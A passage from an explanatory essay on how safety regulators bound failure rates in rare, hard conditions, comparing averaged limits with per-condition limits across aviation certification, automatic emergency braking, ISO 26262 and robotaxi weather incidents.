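- Given any single hidden failure, the remaining probability of catastrophe must be "remote", which means on the order of 10^−5 per flight hour or less.
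- For each failure that could complete the catastrophe, the probabilities of the hidden failures that combine with it must add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

The table shows four designs with the same overall probability.

| Chance that the hidden fault is present | Hourly probability of the second failure | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−2 | 10^−7 | 10^−9 | Hidden fault too common |
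| 10^−3 | 10^−6 | 10^−9 | Passes |
| 10^−4 | 10^−5 | 10^−9 | Passes |
| 10^−5 | 10^−4 | 10^−9 | Second failure too likely |

In the last design, an aircraft with the hidden fault has a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe every hour, even though all four designs would be equally acceptable by the average alone. Its passengers don't benefit from the rest of the fleet being free of the fault. The 10^−5 limit protects them, but it is stricter than the average limit only when the hidden fault's probability is below 10^−4.

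The FAA guidance applies the limits to an example with flights of 2.5 hours. One hidden fault has a probability of 10^−5, and either of two further failures would then cause a catastrophe. These failures have rates of 2 × 10^−5 and 10^−5 per hour, so the two combinations have probabilities of only 5 × 10^−10 and 2.5 × 10^−10. But once the hidden fault exists, the two rates add up to 3 × 10^−5 per hour, and the design does not meet the limits.

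Another combination in the example fails because the fault can stay hidden for too long. It occurs at 4 × 10^−6 per hour and mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is present can reach 4 in 1,000. Checking every 250 hours would reduce this to the limit. In the braking example, inspections can't make ice less common.

The FAA had proposed applying the 1-in-1,000 limit to every latent failure that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this would include failures that are dangerous only in combination with several others. The FAA moved the wider limit into its guidance, as one way of showing that a manufacturer has minimised the time a failure stays hidden. It also exempted systems that meet the ordinary limits even if the latent failure is assumed to be present, because the manufacturer has then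 shown that the hard condition is safe enough however often it occurs.

A companion rule covers jammed flight controls. The manufacturer must assume that the jam has happened, at any position the control normally reaches and in almost any phase of flight. Further failures that could then prevent a safe landing must have a combined probability of 1 in 1,000 or less. That limit is loose by aviation standards, but the manufacturer can't loosen it further by arguing that jams are rare.

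Testing can't establish the smallest figures. Certifying 10^−9 per hour at β = 0.001 would take about 6.9 billion flight hours without a failure. Manufacturers instead calculate the probability of each combination from the failure rates of its parts. The FAA warns that these rates are often imprecise and that a calculation alone is generally not enough for catastrophic failures. The ban on single-point failures and the limits on hidden faults give some protection if the calculated average is wrong.

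### Pedestrian braking in the dark

NHTSA's Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, adopted in 2024, requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks and includes tests in darkness. Carmakers can't expect people to stop driving at night, so road vehicles have no equivalent of the flight manual's wind limits. IIHS, whose crash study found no benefit from pedestrian braking on unlit roads, had petitioned for a requirement in 2022.

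The standard's track tests use a mannequin that crosses the car's path, stands in it or moves along it. NHTSA specifies tests in daylight and in darkness, and the dark tests include separate runs with low and high beams. The car must stop without touching the mannequin, so a carmaker can't offset a collision in the dark with good results in daylight, or a collision on low beams with good results on high beams.

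The standard permits no failures, but passing a single run is weak evidence of a low failure rate. A car that hits the mannequin in 20% of dark runs would still pass one 80% of the time. Under US law, carmakers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA may test them afterwards. A single contact can show that a car doesn't comply, which gives carmakers a reason to run many more tests than NHTSA does and to build in a margin, though they decide how large it is.

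The standard as adopted gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply, so no car sold in 2026 has to meet it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, asked a federal appeals court to review the standard in January 2025.

### How the three approaches differ

| | Automatic landing | Equipment failures | Pedestrian braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who fixes the regions | EASA lists variables; the manufacturer finds the worst values and may exclude some | The FAA sets rules for conditions and flight phases; the manufacturer identifies the failures | NHTSA specifies the test conditions |
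| Limit in a hard condition | 10^−5 for most touchdown events | Usually 10^−9 per hour for a catastrophe; 10^−5 given a hidden fault | No contact in a test |
| Main evidence | Simulation, checked by test landings | Calculation from failure rates, with engineering judgement | Track tests |

The numbers in the middle row measure different things. An aircraft that touches down slightly too early has exceeded a limit but may be undamaged, while the FAA's 10^−9 refers to the loss of an aircraft. The braking standard gives no probability, so its "no contact" can't be ranked against either figure.

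More importantly, NHTSA chooses the hard conditions itself, whereas EASA requires the applicant to find them. NHTSA's fixed list is easy to enforce, and a carmaker can't redefine darkness to suit its product. But a car can pass and still fail in conditions that aren't on the list. In the dark-track tests of three SUVs, two didn't slow down for a mannequin with reflective strips, a fault that tests with an ordinary mannequin could miss. EASA's requirement to find the most adverse value of each variable can uncover weaknesses that the regulator didn't anticipate, but it depends on a simulator that is accurate at the extremes, where there are the fewest real landings to check it against.

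## When the average is the right quantity to bound

Money spent to meet a failure limit in a rare, hard condition could have prevented failures elsewhere. Several economists and statisticians who study risk regulation therefore argue that regulators should reduce total harm rather than the worst failure rate. Their argument depends on four premises when applied to a controller.

1. The aim is to minimise total expected harm.
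2. Every violation does equal harm.
3. The weights of the operating conditions are known and stable.
4. It does not matter who bears the risk.

If all four are true, V is the right quantity to bound. The expected number of violations in N runs is N × V, so expected harm is proportional to V, whichever conditions the violations happen in.

The first premise is the utilitarian view of risk, which ranks policies by the sum of everyone's expected utility. The economist John Harsanyi defended it in 1955 by showing that if each person and society as a whole follow expected-utility theory, and society prefers whatever everyone prefers, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. *Assessing risky social situations* lists the utilitarian view as one of three competing approaches and notes that welfare economists have not agreed on any of them.

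### A fixed safety budget

Suppose a second braking controller fails in 1% of stops on dry road, 1% in rain and 5% on ice, with the same weights as before (0.90, 0.09 and 0.01). Its makers have $9 million, enough for one of two improvements. One would halve the failure rate on dry road. The other would cut the rate on ice to 1%, the same as on the other two surfaces. The table gives the expected failures per million stops.

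| Surface | No change | Improve dry road | Improve ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 9,000 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| Rain | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Ice | 500 | 500 | 100 |
| Total | 10,400 | 5,900 | 10,000 |

A 1% limit on every surface would force the makers to improve braking on ice, resulting in 4,100 more failures per million stops than if they improved braking on dry road. Over a million stops, each prevented failure costs $2,000 on dry road and $22,500 on ice.

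Viscusi (2000), in *Risk Equity*, argues that regulators should equalise the cost per life saved across risks, instead of the risks themselves, and that this would save more lives. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* likewise recommends cost-effectiveness analysis for deciding where limited resources would reduce the most harm.

Following this reasoning does not always mean neglecting rare conditions. The controller in the three-surface example fails in 40% of icy stops, which is 4,000 failures per million stops on all surfaces. Cutting that rate to 1% would prevent 3,900 of them, while eliminating every failure on dry road would prevent only 900. If the two improvements were equally hard to make, someone who cared only about V would also choose the one on ice.

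### Exposure ratings in ISO 26262

Carmakers already give less weight to rare situations when they follow ISO 26262, the international standard for hazards caused by malfunctioning vehicle electronics. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes how analysts rate each hazardous event for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (up to C3), which is how easily an average driver could avoid the harm. Exposure is the probability of being in a situation where the malfunction is dangerous.

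If none of the ratings is zero, their sum determines how rigorously the carmaker must develop the part. A sum of 10 requires the strictest level, D, while 9, 8 and 7 require C, B and A. Lower sums require none of these levels. A malfunction that could kill and that drivers can hardly control is rated S3 and C3. It requires level D in a very common situation (E4) but only level A in a very rare one (E1).

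*SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for language models that do this kind of analysis, includes a simple rule-based method for comparison. It rates exposure on city streets and highways as E4 and lowers the rating by one step if the weather isn't clear or visibility is low. That step is enough to turn a D into a C. All 18 language-model configurations did better than these rules on exposure, so weather alone doesn't predict the rating well.

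ISO 26262 doesn't set a bound on V. *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that the standard has no explicit criteria for acceptable risk. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) comes closer by giving each hazard a share of a total risk budget. In the terms used here, that limits π_k V_k. If ice gets a tenth of a 1% budget, π_k V_k can be at most 0.1%, so with π_k = 1%, the failure rate on ice can be at most 10%.

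A total budget also removes a loophole. Under the framework, analysts can define a scenario more narrowly, which may lower its exposure. If they rate each event separately, splitting "ice" into ten narrower scenarios could lower the level required for all ten. Under a fixed budget, the ten scenarios have to share the allowance for ice.

Other regulators do not relax requirements because a condition is rare. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, gives the example of a machine with dangerous moving parts. If good practice requires a guard, the guard must be in place however briefly anyone uses the machine. This is closer to the FAA's treatment of ordinary icing, which manufacturers must assume is always present.

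### When failures differ in harm

A stop that is a metre too long on dry road may do no damage, while a car that slides 12 metres on ice may hit someone. In the budget example, improving performance on dry road prevents 4,500 failures and improving it on ice prevents 400. Improving performance on ice is therefore the better choice if a failure there does more than 11.25 times as much harm as a failure on dry road.

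A defender of the average can reply by weighting failures by severity. If h_k is the harm from a failure in region k, the quantity to bound becomes

Σ π_k h_k V_k.

Testers can estimate the harm-weighted average with ordinary tests by sampling each region in proportion to π_k h_k. If a failure on ice does ten times as much harm as one elsewhere, ice makes up 9.2% of the tests instead of 1%, and 688 runs without a failure limit the failure rate on ice to 10.9%. Without the weighting, the same number of runs would give no useful limit on that rate. The weighted failure rate is still an average, so a rare enough condition can have a high failure rate.

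Some engineers set a separate limit for each level of severity. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) uses a "risk norm", the shortest acceptable average time between accidents that cause a given degree of injury. The permitted probability of hitting a pedestrian in any one encounter is the average time between encounters divided by this norm. Suppose the norm is 10 million hours. If a car meets a pedestrian every 10 hours in town and every 1,000 hours on highways, it may hit one in a million of those it meets in town and one in 10,000 on highways. The norm is stricter for more serious injuries, but the permitted probability is still higher where encounters are rarer. The car meets the limits by adjusting its maximum speed to how often it meets pedestrians and how well it can avoid hitting them.

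Severity weights are also hard to agree on. HSE notes that there are no generally accepted values for comparing harms such as the death of a child and the death of an elderly person. *Promoting Equity through Equitable Risk Tradeoffs* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2023) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency applied a 37% discount to the value of deaths among people aged 65 and older in a 2003 analysis of air pollution. The agency dropped the discount after a public outcry. Weights for property damage and minor injuries are probably less controversial, but a braking certificate would need weights that compare these harms with deaths.

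### When the weights change

The weights vary by season, place and use, so the third premise often fails. They can also depend on the controller. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that how often a car meets a type of scenario necessarily depends on its driving system. For instance, a car that takes steep short cuts will meet more icy slopes. Engineers can measure the weights while the same controller is driving, but a software update may change them.

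Defenders of the average can respond by bounding V under several mixes. Suppose the testers add a winter mix of 70% dry road, 10% rain and 20% ice. A 1% limit on the winter average limits the failure rate on ice to 5%. Certifying both mixes at β = 0.001 takes 757 clean runs for each, or 1,514 in all.

That is the same number of runs as in the earlier plan, which combined a random mix with separate runs on ice. That plan limits the failure rate on ice to 1%, and its two certificates together imply a limit of about 1.3% on the winter average. For a team mainly worried about ice, testing on ice is therefore the better use of the runs. The winter mix is useful if the team wants to allow some trade-off between surfaces. For example, a controller that fails in 3% of icy stops and 0.1% of others has a winter average of 0.68%, which is within the limit.

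Adding more mixes brings the two approaches closer together. One possible mix consists entirely of the worst region, so keeping V below 1% in every mix requires a 1% limit in every region.

### When the same people bear the risk

Suppose all the icy stops in the budget example happen in one district. Its residents make 2% of all stops, half on ice and half on dry road. The two improvements then affect residents and other drivers very differently.

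| Failure rate | Improve dry road | Improve ice |
|---|---|---|
| District residents | 2.75% | 1.00% |
| Everyone else | 0.55% | 1.00% |
| All drivers | 0.59% | 1.00% |

The cheaper way to prevent failures leaves residents with five times the failure rate of other drivers. This would be objectionable under the "equity-based" criterion HSE describes, which starts from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In practice, the criterion usually sets a maximum risk for any individual. For members of the public, HSE suggests limiting the chance of death from a risk imposed on them in the wider interest of society to 1 in 10,000 per year.

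One of HSE's own examples shows why a low average risk may not settle whether action is needed. In the late 1990s, the annual risk of death from gas in Great Britain, averaged over the whole population, was 1 in 1,510,000, below the 1 in a million that HSE generally regards as very low. HSE still took firm enforcement action where appropriate, because some landlords were avoiding the cost of simple safety checks and putting their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. In HSE's words, such concerns "override averaged numerical considerations".

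Kniesner and Viscusi, by contrast, want governments to start by placing the same value on reducing risk for everyone, and to give extra weight to disadvantaged groups only under a consistent policy that also states what is lost by doing so. In the icy district, improving performance on ice prevents 400 failures, all among residents. Improving performance on dry road prevents 50 among residents and 4,450 among other drivers. A policymaker would have to count a resident's failure as nearly 13 times as important as anyone else's to prefer the improvement on ice.

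That calculation clarifies the disagreement but does not resolve it, because someone who thinks residents have a right to protection may not accept that enough benefits to other people could outweigh that right. According to HSE, individual limits can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases at disproportionate cost, while comparing costs and benefits sets no upper limit on anyone's risk. HSE therefore sets a ceiling on individual risk and relies mainly on cost-benefit comparisons below it. The makers could choose to improve dry road under a 3% ceiling on any district's failure rate, but not under a 2% ceiling.

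Limiting each person's risk is different from limiting the failure rate in each condition, because a person's risk over a year is itself an average across the conditions they meet. A driver who meets ice once a year may have a low annual risk even if the controller often fails on ice. If fairness between people is the only concern, bounding V for each group's own mix of conditions is enough.

### When failures come together

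Ice usually lasts for hours or days and covers many roads at once. Suppose a fleet makes a million stops a year at a steady rate, and ice covers every road for 1% of the year, or 3.65 days. With the controller from the three-surface example, the fleet has about 1,100 failures a day while the ice lasts and fewer than four a day the rest of the year. V is still 0.535%, because an average does not depend on when the failures happen.

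The timing of failures affects how much harm they do. Suppose emergency services can handle 100 failures a day, and each additional failure that day does three times as much harm because help comes late. The year's total harm is then about 2.4 times what it would be if the same failures were spread evenly over the year.

A San Francisco storm on November 18, 2026 gave a small example of failures happening at the same time. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, reports that several Waymo robotaxis apparently stalled on the same street that morning. A passenger elsewhere in the city said their car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half. The passenger could no longer reach Waymo's support line and guessed that too many people were calling at once.

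Regulators can set a separate limit on large events. HSE considers an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years. Regulators often draw such a limit as a line on a graph, with the number of deaths on one axis and the permitted frequency of accidents at least that deadly on the other.

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that these lines can lead to inconsistent decisions. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give an example with two systems. On average, one has an accident every ten years that kills 10 people, and the other has an accident every hundred years that kills 100. The criterion line permits accidents that kill n or more people at most 1/n times a year, so each system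 is at its limit. If a regulator assesses the two together and doubles the limit, they reach at most 55% of it, and the combined risk seems comfortably low although neither system has changed. Expected deaths don't have this problem, since each system causes an average of one death a year and the two together cause two.

Limits on each surface can produce the same inconsistency. Suppose one fleet fails in 1.5% of icy stops and another of the same size fails in 1.5% of dry stops, with no other failures. Each fleet breaks a 1% limit, but their pooled failure rate is 0.75% on each surface, which meets the limit. A regulator can prevent this by applying the limits to each controller separately, as a per-condition certificate does. That doesn't answer Evans and Verlander's other objection, that a rule based on a system's worst feature ignores everything else. The budget example shows how serious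 this problem can be.

They would instead minimise expected "disutility", or average harm. A defender of the average can then account for clustering by counting a failure as more harmful when many others happen at the same time. Testers would also need to know how many cars will be on the road in the same storm, because they can't measure how harm grows with the number of failures by testing one car at a time.

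### Refusing to operate

A ban on driving on ice would keep the car out of the rare condition, as wind limits do for automatic landing. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* notes that changing a product's definition so that a hazardous scenario becomes less likely or less harmful usually reduces risk more than any other measure.

The table shows the effect of refusing to drive on ice in the three-surface example. Availability is the share of the original stops that the car still makes, and V is the failure rate among those stops. The last two rows assume that the ice the car fails to recognise is no more dangerous than the rest.

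| Policy | Availability | V | Failure rate on remaining icy stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drive | 100% | 0.535% | 40% |
| Refuse all icy stops | 99% | 0.136% | No icy stops |
| Recognise and refuse 80% of icy stops | 99.2% | 0.217% | 40% |
| As above, but also refuse 5% of other stops by mistake | 94.3% | 0.221% | 40% |

Even imperfect recognition more than halves V. It doesn't protect a passenger whose car fails to recognise the ice, and if the unrecognised ice is mostly black ice, the failure rate in the third column of figures could be higher than 40%. Because ice is so rare, false alarms quickly become the main drawback. In the last row, 86% of the refused stops would not have been on ice.

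A limit on V therefore needs a minimum availability alongside it, or the makers could meet the limit by refusing nearly every trip. The calculation also leaves out what passengers do when they are refused a trip. If they drive themselves on ice, the risk moves to another car.

Recognising the condition isn't enough if the car then drives on. On April 20, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and continued. Navarro and Clayton (2026) report in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* that the flood swept the car into a creek. Nobody was hurt. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from operating at times and places with a raised risk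 of flooding on faster roads. This ruled out more driving than avoiding only the flooded roads would have, but the cars no longer had to make the right decision at the edge of the water.

Withdrawing late can create a hazard too. In the San Francisco storm, one of the stalled cars blocked one of the few passable lanes on a flooded street. Waymo paused its service at about 11 a.m., about 40 minutes after a passer-by filmed that car. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that Waymo said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before the pause.

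Five days later, Waymo acted earlier, stopping its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on November 23 because of forecast storms and unusually high tides, ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports. A forecast gives enough time to get every car off the road but doesn't show which streets will flood, so the company also gave up trips that would have been safe. The city had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, which probably made the pause less disruptive.

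Research on models that decline to answer when their confidence is low suggests another problem. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that declining usually raises average accuracy but can widen the gaps between groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) adds that it can lower accuracy for the groups where accuracy is already lowest. A car could have the same problem if it refused stops whenever its controller's confidence was low. Suppose 60 of 100 icy stops would succeed and 40 would fail, and the controller has low confidence in 30 of the successes but only 10 of the failures. Refusing those 40 stops leaves 30 failures in 60, which raises the failure rate on ice from 40% to 50%.

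The 2020 study found that declining can work well if the model is already equally accurate for every group. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) describes how the researchers achieved this with group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to do as well as possible on the group where it performs worst. For a car, that would mean improving the controller on ice before deciding when it should refuse to drive.

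Even perfect recognition would affect people unequally. If cars refused every icy stop, residents of the icy district would lose half of their stops and other drivers would lose none, although average availability would still be 99%.
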